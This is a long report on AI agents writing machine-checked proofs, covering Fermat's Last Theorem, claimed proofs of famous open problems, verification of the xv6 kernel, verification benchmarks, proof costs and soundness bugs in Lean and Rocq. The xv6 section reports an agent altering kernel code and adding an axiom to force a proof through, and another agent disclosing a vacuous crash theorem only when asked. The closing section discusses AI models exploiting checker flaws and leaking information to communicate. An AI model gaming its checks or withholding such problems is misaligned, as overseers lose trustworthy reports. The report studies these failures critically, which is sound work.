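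The agents repeatedly overestimated how long the work would take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, records that on the fifth morning their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day, one agent needed only two hours and sixteen minutes for a step that another had estimated at "weeks", largely because a proof it had written earlier already contained the hard part.

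Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On the last morning, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another had caught the error by calculating a case that the first had only argued for. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so the final result was not at risk, but agents could have spent days trying to prove the lemma.

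People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Otherwise they offered encouragement and occasional advice on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" from Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia developed Prove2Me. But the agents relied heavily on existing human mathematics. They built on Mathlib, followed a published exposition of a simplified version of Wiles's proof, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another human-led project.

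After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the team still had to check for circular proofs. The platform compiles each proof separately, so in principle two statements could each have an accepted proof that relies on the other. The team recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as a single Lean project, which ruled this out. The build also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that Mathlib also relies on.

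The proof is complete but hard to reuse. Anthropic published Claude's own comparison of the proof with Buzzard's project, which describes several defects. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The agents proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs. When the proof was moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files had to be repaired individually. For an output guarantee, a proof's validity matters more than its elegance, but software changes constantly, and a proof that breaks with every update would need continual repair.

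It is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the platform. Anthropic and DAPLab both credit it with rescuing the project, but they are describing their own work, and nobody has published a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their earlier projects, where the models and the organisation improved at the same time.

Smaller teams have also completed large formalizations on Prove2Me. Anthropic's researchers used agents on three personal Claude Max subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together entirely through the platform and finished in three days. Earlier in the summer, six agents on two people's subscriptions had formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, a branch of decision theory, writing 151,000 lines in 13 days. Chen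 and colleagues compare this with an algebraic combinatorics textbook formalized a few months earlier with an older model, which took 130,000 lines and 30,000 agent runs. The two books differ in difficulty, so the figures show only that a project of this size no longer needs a company's computing budget.

### Finding new proofs

In all these projects, the agents formalized mathematics that people had already proved. They started with a theorem known to be true and a rough outline of its proof, and their main work was to fill in the details that human authors leave out. Someone looking for a new proof may not know whether the statement is true, and a promising approach can fail after months of work. Starting in September 2026, AI systems also produced important new results, along with formal proofs of them.

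On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed. OpenAI proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 agents running on a non-public model found the proof.

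Most of the time went into finding the proof, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The agents found it in about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The search used about 130 billion output tokens, more than twenty times as many as the whole Fermat run, although the comparison is rough because the models differ.

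In early December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that can be matched continuously with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly. A single exception, called an exotic sphere, would refute it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The accompanying papers also include an argument that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

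The main paper reaches the result by a different route from the Lean proof, using a tool called Khovanov homology. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the mathematics behind that route, was delighted but wrote in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the paper's argument had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison immediately set up a public project to formalize the argument and invited readers to send their AIs to help.

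*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, observes that mathematicians now release Lean proofs before they have written a readable account. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Levent Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, reported Lean-verified proofs of the three results they had made public. He held back another result because Lean had not finished verifying it.

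### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took this furthest on 20 November with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib already contained the statement to be proved:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
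    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is one half.

The proof runs to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies that it is correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without error and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

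The checks don't provide an explanation. Leo Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no readable paper because the written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Mathematicians can still be confident in the result, because they understand the four-line statement and a machine has checked the rest.

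The amount of human guidance varied widely. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, using his own expertise to guide it. Most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

### What mathematics supplies

Mathematicians had agreed on the statements of the most famous of these problems long before AI proved them. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) formalized the theory of the zeta function and stated the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before there was a proof to compare with it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* says that Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's statements of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal version matches the claim. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI's prescriptions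 to harm no patient, and people may disagree about what it should be.

The agents also started from Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by more than 700 contributors. This advantage may matter less than it seems, because the Fermat agents built much of the missing theory themselves in under two weeks. However, Fermat's theorem is stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers, so an agent that defined a modular curve badly might have made the proof harder to find but could not have changed the theorem's meaning. In a proof about a medical AI, the description of the patient's body is part of the theorem, so an agent's mistake there would change what the theorem means.

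Mathematicians also had no deadline. Wiles's proof was 31 years old when the agents began to formalize it, and another year's delay would have done no harm. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open million-dollar problem and a few others, and could announce whichever one they solved first. A negative answer also counted as a success, as in the Navier–Stokes and Poincaré results. A developer who wants to release an AI system needs a proof about that particular system before the release date, and a disproof means the system has to change.

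## Does skill at proving theorems carry over to proving software correct?

Software is a natural first use for output guarantees, because a program is already a formal object and much of the world model needed to verify it is a description of the computer it runs on. In September 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich presented a machine-checked proof of a complete operating system kernel in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, and by 11 October they had extended it to several programs that run on the kernel. AI agents wrote nearly all of the proof, and the whole effort took 102 days. So AI's skill at writing proofs does carry over to software, but AI is still bad at designing a large proof, which means deciding what each part of the program should guarantee and finding the facts that stay true while the program runs.

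### How proofs about software differ

A theorem about software often has the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before the code C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. One example from the proof of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, is about swapping two capabilities, which are tokens that give programs access to resources. If the kernel has no dangling pointers (references to things that no longer exist) before the swap code runs, it has none afterwards.

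*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, without web access on a seL4 theorem that experts proved in three short steps. Both models identified the project, but neither found a proof. They misused a tactic specific to this kind of proof or cited lemmas that don't exist. Large software projects develop their own tactics and lemmas, and there are few examples to learn them from. seL4 has about 20,000 theorems and lemmas, far fewer than Mathlib.

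Software proofs also need invariants, conditions that hold at every moment of a run, and someone has to invent them. Suppose a counter starts at 0, a program keeps adding 2 to it, and we want to prove that it never reaches 7. Knowing that the counter is not 7 now isn't enough, because it might be 5 and become 7 at the next step. The proof needs a stronger condition, that the counter is even. This holds at the start, adding 2 preserves it, and it rules out 7. Mathematicians strengthen claims in the same way in proofs by induction, but invariants for real programs can be very long. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in one verified operating system that needs 149 lines of invariants.

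Concurrency multiplies the cases a proof must cover. To add 1 to a shared counter, a processor core may read the value, add 1 and write the result back. If two cores both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. These steps can occur in 20 different orders with two cores and about 370 million billion with eight, so a proof can't go through them one at a time.

Statements about software are longer as well. The average function in Yang and colleagues' collection has a proof of about 50 lines that depends on 496 lines of specification, while the Riemann hypothesis takes four lines to state using Mathlib's definitions. Each new version of a program also needs a new proof.

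### Writing a program and its proof together

Some benchmarks test vericoding, in which an AI receives a specification and writes the code and a proof that the code meets it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) presents the largest one, with 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs.

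In one task, the model must write a function that adds two numbers given as lists of binary digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs, but the model may use any method. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

Between them, the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. These rates exclude tasks that failed the team's quality checks and one large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which the team reported separately.

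Lean came last even though AI had done its best formal mathematics in it. Bursuc and colleagues think this is mainly because the models' training data included Lean proofs about mathematics but few about programs. Dafny and Verus also automate more of the proof by passing each condition to an automatic solver. The model only has to add hints, such as loop invariants, where the solver gets stuck, whereas in Lean it has to construct the proof.

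The languages didn't have the same mix of tasks, however, and AI had translated many specifications from one language to another. When the team inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. A model could solve such a task without writing the intended program.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this source of doubt by writing identical requirements for 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The order of the languages stayed the same, so uneven tasks can't be the only cause of the gap between them. Repeated repair tripled Gemini's success rate in Dafny, but an open model, GPT-OSS, soon stopped improving. In Verus and Lean, models often got stuck on errors in using the language before they reached the logic of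 the algorithm.

### Proving code that already exists

Scores are higher when the program already exists and the model only has to prove it correct. On an older Dafny benchmark of 782 such tasks, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. Those programs were mostly small. VeruSAGE-Bench, from Yang and colleagues, tests the same skill on real systems, with 849 tasks from eight verified Rust projects, including operating systems, a memory allocator and a storage system. In each task, the model writes the proof for one function. It receives the function's specification, any executable code, and the statements, but not the proofs, of the lemmas used in the human proof.

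Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 81% of them, using an ordinary coding agent that could run Verus any number of times. It probably had not memorised the answers, because it also proved 83% of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system whose code was not public when the experiments began.

Atmosphere's developers had also left the proofs for some functions unfinished. Sonnet 4.5 completed the proofs for 23 of 25 such functions, as well as a file of lemmas, five of which needed correcting. One of the five was that removing the first element of a list leaves a list that doesn't contain that element. After several failed proofs, the model found a counterexample, the list [1, 1]. For 17 of the 25 functions, the developers had already written much of the proof. Sonnet 4.5 finished 16 of these when given the partial proofs, but only six without them.

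Its worst results came from Anvil, a project that verifies software for managing computer clusters, where it proved only 37% of the tasks from one controller. It often failed where the human proof had introduced a stronger invariant. In another project, the developers had hidden some definitions and provided lemmas about them to keep the proof manageable. Sonnet 4.5 often treated the hidden definitions as necessary, although the lemmas were enough.

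He and colleagues tested a different method on seL4 and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in their test set. A small language model, trained on seL4's existing proofs, generates proof steps one at a time, and the proof assistant Isabelle carries them out. Other programs repair faulty steps and discard any branch for which they find a counterexample. If the search fails, an older automatic prover tries to finish the proof. An earlier attempt with language models trained on seL4 had proved only 88 of 1,077 theorems. Another recent system, AutoReal, reached 51.67% on its own seL4 test.

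| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it has to write | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding (September 2025) | A specification | A program and its proof | 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus, 17.9% in Lean (single models) |
| AlgoVeri (2026) | A specification, the same in all three languages | A classical algorithm and its proof | 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus, 7.8% in Lean |
| VeruSAGE-Bench (2025) | A specification, any code, and statements of useful lemmas | The proof of one function | 81% |
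| seL4 theorems (He and colleagues, July 2026) | A theorem and the project's library | A proof, step by step | 77.6% |

VeruSAGE-Bench and the seL4 tests start from projects that experts had already divided into provable pieces, with the invariants and lemmas stated, while Vericoding tasks come with no such plan. The table therefore doesn't show that operating systems are easier to verify than textbook algorithms. The models, the number of attempts and the tools also differ, and nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the gap in scores. The general-purpose models in all these tests date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of 2026.

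High scores on separate theorems also don't show that AI can verify a complete system. Sonnet 4.5 failed 161 of the 849 tasks, and a single unproved lemma is enough to leave a system's main theorem unproved.

### The xv6 kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich tried using AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT for teaching. Its kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. xv6 was not designed to be easy to verify, but Kaashoek helped write it and knew it well. The proof is written in Rocq, and the agents ran on Claude models.

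The main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can only respond with `hello world` or one of a few permitted error messages, such as when it runs out of memory. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and power cuts. If a user saves a word to a file and the machine then loses power and restarts, a command that prints the file must print that word.

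This promise is short, but almost all of the kernel has to work for it to hold. The kernel has to find the right program on the disk, load it, share eight processor cores among the running programs, respond to interrupts at any moment and restore the disk after a crash. A mistake in any of these could put the wrong text on the screen. Rocq would reject the proof of the main theorem if two parts of the kernel had incompatible specifications, so the intermediate specifications did not all need careful checking.

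The theorem also covers programs that nobody has verified. A user can run one in a sandbox, which blocks it from opening new files or stopping other programs. The program can still print anything until the next restart, but it can't corrupt the kernel or change any file that it wasn't given access to. To prove this, the agents had to consider every instruction that a program might execute. One instruction lets an ordinary program put a processor core to sleep, which is harmless because the kernel regains control at the next timer interrupt.

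### The machine as a world model

In guaranteed safe AI terms, the world model here is a formal description of a computer. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V processor design, publishes such a description for a single core. It specifies how the core fetches, decodes and carries out each instruction and translates memory addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, a disk, serial ports, an interrupt controller and power failures. Their proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

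To handle every possible interleaving, the proofs use concurrent separation logic, which tracks which part of a program owns which piece of memory. Suppose a lock protects a shared counter. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A core that acquires the lock also acquires the counter, and must return both when it finishes. No other core can access the counter in the meantime, so the proof can treat an addition to the counter as if only one core were running. The agents proved each function this way, and a general theorem extends the result to every possible interleaving.

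The authors checked their model of the computer with 77 tests on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the disk in their model carried out requests in order, but the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and repaired the proofs. Rocq had accepted the original proofs because the theorem was true of the disk in the model.

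Through the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in `grep`, a program that searches text. Creating too many links to a file made a counter overflow and could crash the kernel. After loading a new program, a core might run leftover instructions from an old one. Another bug had stayed hidden because developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator whose default settings differ from the official RISC-V specification. The official processor description also had a bug that let one core restore a memory mapping that another had just removed.

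### What the people had to do

The finished proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel, although some concern the programs that run on the kernel. Agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines, and other tools generated the rest. The authors sent the agents 6,058 prompts, totaling about 160,000 words. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and in a typical one, the authors asked an agent to finish the proof of a particular function. They used the long prompts mostly to settle design questions.

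They had to do this because the agents were bad at finding useful abstractions. For the file system, the agents described every function in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. The researchers made them introduce the ideas of a file, a directory and a directory tree, and the agents then completed the proofs. People also had to work out which part of the kernel should own which shared data. Once a function had a clear specification and the invariants were in place, the agents could usually prove it correct.

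Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to its goal. The authors then threw the work away and started again with more precise instructions. They attribute these failures to their not fully understanding what they had asked for. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. Because each attempt took little effort, the authors could give an agent a rough specification, let it fail, and learn from where it got stuck.

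An agent could also hide a problem while trying to solve it. One agent could not prove that the kernel allocates file records safely, so it changed the kernel's code, and on another attempt it added an axiom. The authors caught both changes. The agent had not noticed that a bug in another function made the claim unprovable. Near the end of the project, the authors learned that their theorem about crashes was empty because it assumed every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document but mentioned it only when the authors asked whether the work was finished.

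The agents did much better at keeping the proof up to date. Because the proof is about the compiled kernel, even a small change to the source code can move instructions and break proofs throughout the project. The agents updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the typical update took 35 minutes. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because an extra check in the new code required a different specification. Agents later translated the whole project from Rocq into Lean with far less supervision than the original had needed.

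### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze as soon as it started would satisfy it. xv6 does produce output when run, but the proof doesn't cover liveness, the property that every program eventually makes progress. It also doesn't show that programs can't leak information to one another. A kernel meant to contain an untrusted AI would need to prevent such leaks, because the AI could use them to communicate.

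The guarantee also applies only to computers that behave like the model. Modern processors sometimes carry out memory operations out of order, and the standard RISC-V rules permit more reordering than the model does. The theorem's statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions from the project and more than 21,000 lines of the official processor description. Of the project's lines, 1,591 describe the permitted behaviour and most of the rest describe the machine. To know exactly what the theorem guarantees, a reader has to understand or trust all of these lines.

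### Many small proofs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) covers much more code, with 77,700 lines of Ada/SPARK and 49,280 proof obligations. SPARK is a version of the programming language Ada made for verification. Programmers write conditions into the code, and SPARK's tools generate separate obligations to prove that these conditions hold and that errors such as reading past the end of a list cannot occur. Automatic solvers then try to prove each obligation.

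Philipp's code has nearly twelve times as many lines as the xv6 kernel, and about two proof obligations for every three lines. The number of obligations doesn't show how much the proofs establish, because one obligation may require only that a value stay within its range. The xv6 theorem connects a whole machine to the text on its screen. Proving SPARK's obligations guarantees only that the code meets the conditions the programmer wrote down and is free of the errors SPARK's tools look for. The proofs missed some defects in Philipp's code.

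## How much has the cost of a checked proof fallen?

The closest comparison available, between two operating system kernels, suggests that verifying a line of code now takes about a sixteenth of the human labour it took in 2009. Reported reductions in labour on smaller projects range from a factor of 4 to a factor of 300. The range is wide mainly because AI saves far more labour on writing proofs than on deciding what to prove.

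### What proofs cost when people wrote them

The usual baseline for software is the seL4 kernel. Its first proof took about 20 person-years over four years and came to more than 200,000 lines, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that each line of code took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. In mathematics, Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture also took about 20 person-years and came to about 500,000 lines.

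Klein's group, which verified seL4, put the cost at about five times that of good ordinary engineering. That was already cheaper than the strictest conventional certification, which few developers need. Kleppmann points out that for most software, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs needed to remove them. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs.

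### Two kernels compared

The comparison below assumes that Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on all 102 days that the xv6 proof took, and that a person-year has 220 working days.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Human labour | 4,400 person-days | 204 person-days |
| Labour per line of code | 0.51 person-days | 0.03 person-days |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
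| Proof per line of code | 23 lines | 240 lines |
| Proof per person-day | 45 lines | 7,800 lines |

Labour per line of code fell about sixteenfold. Labour per line of proof fell about 170-fold, but that figure overstates the gain from AI, because extra lines of proof have no value in themselves. Some of the extra length comes from a more detailed theorem, about compiled code running on eight cores. Some comes from the agents spelling out many routine steps that a human prover would leave to an automatic search. Spelling them out made the proof quicker to check. The later Lean translation is about half as long.

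The sixteenfold figure is only a rough guide. In some ways xv6 was the harder target, because it has a file system and interrupts can arrive while kernel code is running. The verified seL4 kernel used a single core and mostly avoided such interruptions. But the seL4 proof also established that kernel operations finish, which the xv6 proof does not. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also use a mature logic for concurrent programs and an official description of the processor, so an unknown share of the saving came from years of human research on verification.

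### Closer comparisons

Three smaller projects come with an estimate of what the same work, or very similar work, would have taken by hand.

In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, reports that Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of the compiler in about four days, often working through the night unattended. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months. However, Claude had that earlier proof to imitate, so it didn't have to find the method itself.

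Lean's developers (2026) report a smaller saving. Computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the rules that Move, a language for blockchain programs, uses to check that code handles memory references safely. The work produced 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, a quarter to a fifth of the five to six months estimated without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies.

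Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* is at the other extreme. It is a translation of 1,276 statements from a programming textbook, with proofs that the translations are faithful. AI models completed 97% of the statements on their own. People spent about two days on six very hard ones, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed two and three-quarter years for the whole task, about 300 times as long. But a program had generated every specification, so nobody had to decide what a correct translation was. The two days also exclude the work of building that program.

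### Pricing the Fermat proof

The internal model behind the Fermat run's six billion output tokens had no public price. The comparable Claude Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The calculation is then:

- 6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000
- $300,000 ÷ 29,511 theorems = about $10 per theorem
- $300,000 ÷ 13 million lines = about 2.3 cents per line

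Anthropic also counts about 533,000 supporting lemmas inside the proof files. With these included, the price falls to about 53 cents per proved statement. The price per line rises to 2.9 cents without the automatically generated boilerplate.

At an assumed $100,000 per work-year, the Kepler proof cost $2 million, or $4 per line. The Fermat proof appears to have cost less than a hundredth as much per line, but the number of lines in a proof depends partly on style. When Math Inc.'s sphere-packing proof was shortened from 500,000 lines to 200,000, its cost per line rose to two and a half times what it had been. The total costs, $300,000 for Fermat and $2 million for Kepler, depend less on style, but they are for different theorems. Nobody knows what a complete human formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost.

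### What the token price leaves out

Output tokens are only part of the computing bill. At each step, an agent's model also has to process the files, error messages and earlier conversation that it is working from. The xv6 agents took in about 740 tokens for every token they wrote. Nearly all of this input was cached, meaning that the provider had stored it from an earlier step and charged less for it. At the list prices of Claude Fable 5.2, the xv6 tokens would cost:

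| Tokens | Amount | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 235 million | $40 | $9,400 |
| New input | 2.5 billion | $8 | $20,000 |
| Cached input | 171.8 billion | $0.20 | $34,400 |
| Total | | | $63,800 |

Output makes up about 15% of the xv6 total. If the Fermat agents used input in the same proportion, their run would cost about $1.6 million at these prices, compared with $240,000 for output alone. This is a guess, because the two projects organised their agents differently. The xv6 total is also uncertain, because about 9% of the session records are missing and the xv6 team gave much of the routine work to cheaper models. The team actually paid less than $3,000 for subscriptions, plus the rent of several virtual machines, so the cost of a proof depends heavily on how the customer buys the tokens.

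The data on failed attempts is also incomplete. The xv6 records include most of the work that the authors threw away, but the six billion tokens for Fermat appear to cover only the successful run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives no token count for the earlier attempts.

People's time may cost more than all the tokens. The 204 person-days spent on the xv6 proof come to about $93,000 at $100,000 a year, and two senior computer scientists cost more than that. Free tokens would therefore have cut the cost of the proof by less than half.

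Checking the finished proof takes only 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, including 17 minutes to list the axioms that the main theorem relies on. During development, though, the agents had to recheck their work constantly, and waiting for Rocq took up a substantial part of their 2,153 hours of running time. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model, except for whatever part the developer recovers through its prices. A company that had to train its own prover for one project would have a very different bill, because it would bear the whole training cost.

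### Upkeep

The seL4 proofs grew from 200,000 lines to more than 600,000 as the team proved further properties, added features and supported new hardware.

Agents needed little time to keep the xv6 proofs up to date. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured 25 of the 26 updates, and together these took 157 prompts and 39.5 hours of agent time, or 1.8% of the project's total. A typical update changed about 2,800 lines of specifications and proofs. They doubt that human engineers would have been willing to make such repairs after every change. At the typical 35 minutes per update, a program that changed every week would need about 30 hours of agent time a year.

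An update takes much longer when it changes what has to be proved. Adopting a corrected version of the official processor description took 10.9 hours because the proofs about memory addresses needed revision. Strengthening an existing specification was the slowest work in the project, since one change could affect many files and the authors often found the problems one at a time. The 35-minute figure is therefore a fair guide to routine maintenance but not to redesign.

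### Will proofs keep getting cheaper?

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The full report from their research group, Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), gives the rate as a 47% fall each quarter since 2023. If the same rate applied to the Fermat proof, its $300,000 of output would cost about $23,000 after one year and $1,800 after two.

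The five benchmarks behind the estimate cover mathematics, science and games of skill, but not formal proof. The cost of formal proof may follow a similar trend, because the same general-purpose models now write proofs, and proving a given theorem is a fixed target, much like reaching a given benchmark score. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found that cheaper models could prove individual lemmas once a stronger model had planned the work.

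Cheaper models don't always suffice, however. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Arnaud Spiwack (2026), a specialist in programming languages, describes having an agent write and verify a small program that solves logic puzzles. When he tried a cheaper model, the results were "disastrous". As long as a proof needs the best model available, its cost follows the price of that model, which fell by only a fifth between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The 13-fold rate is thus more plausible for proofs that AI can already write easily than for those it can barely write. Researchers could test this directly by having successive models prove the same theorems and recording the full cost each time.

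Larger specifications may also use up some of the savings. In the seL4 project and two others, Klein and colleagues found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions its statement involved. If that pattern holds and proof becomes sixteen times cheaper, the same budget would cover a statement with only four times as many definitions. The pattern comes from proofs written by people, and in a wider archive only about a quarter of the entries followed it, though most of those were about software.

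### The limit on the gain

Even free proofs would not make verified software free. Suppose that writing proofs takes a share s of the total effort, and that AI makes this part k times cheaper while everything else stays the same. The whole project then becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1/(1 − s). If half of a 100-week project is proof, reducing proof time to zero still leaves 50 weeks of work, so the project goes twice as fast. If 90 of the weeks are proof, ten weeks remain and the project goes ten times as fast.

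| Share of effort that is proof | Proof 10 times cheaper | Proof 100 times cheaper | Proof free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |

The row for 0.8 matches the old estimate that verified software costs five times as much as ordinary software, if the entire extra cost is proof. Verified software would then cost the same as ordinary software if proof were free. Spiwack's experience was close to this. Working with the agent was considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but no faster than writing the program without the proof. He spent much of the time on specifications, including a 50-line invariant that he got wrong and had to revise repeatedly. He guesses that the proofs used about a hundred times as many tokens as the program.

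AI can also reduce the work other than proof, which is fixed in the formula. If AI reduced only the proof work, a sixteenfold reduction in effort for a whole kernel would require proof to have been at least 94% of that effort. In the xv6 project, agents also drafted most of the intermediate specifications.

People disagree mainly about the value of s. Kleppmann considers writing a specification "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand, which implies a high s and a large gain. Andrew Dickson objects to guaranteed safe AI on the grounds that the hardest work lies in modelling the world and specifying harm, which implies a low s. If proof is a tenth of the effort, eliminating that work speeds up the whole project by only 11%.

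## Can a proof checker be trusted when an AI is trying to satisfy it?

Output guarantees let people use the work of an AI they don't trust, but only if the checker rejects every bad proof the AI submits. An honest mathematician rarely runs into a flaw in a proof assistant, but a model in training submits millions of attempts and is rewarded for each one that passes, so it may learn to exploit a flaw instead of proving the theorem. A deceptive AI could look for flaws on purpose, and it would probably get better at finding them as it got better at proving theorems.

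During 2026, people using AI found a series of such flaws in Lean and Rocq. Developers fixed the best-documented ones within hours or days. A false proof is now unlikely to get past several up-to-date checkers that different people wrote in different ways, but every main Lean checker has had flaws. An AI can also get a worthless proof approved without exploiting a flaw in the checker.

### One contradiction is enough

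A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. If the proof assistant accepts a single contradiction, every claim becomes provable. Suppose it accepts both a statement P and its negation, and let C be any claim, such as "this program never leaks data". Since P is true, "P or C" is true. But P is also false, so C must be true.

In March, Claude helped find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel, and more Rocq flaws were found later in the year. According to Red Hat (2026), one of these later flaws let users construct a statement equivalent to its own negation. Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions showed nothing wrong. Red Hat lists another flaw, reported in August, under a CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

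Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July describe the first in a series of repairs, which fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug was less serious than the next one because an attacker could use it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways of cheating already existed.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture holds that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

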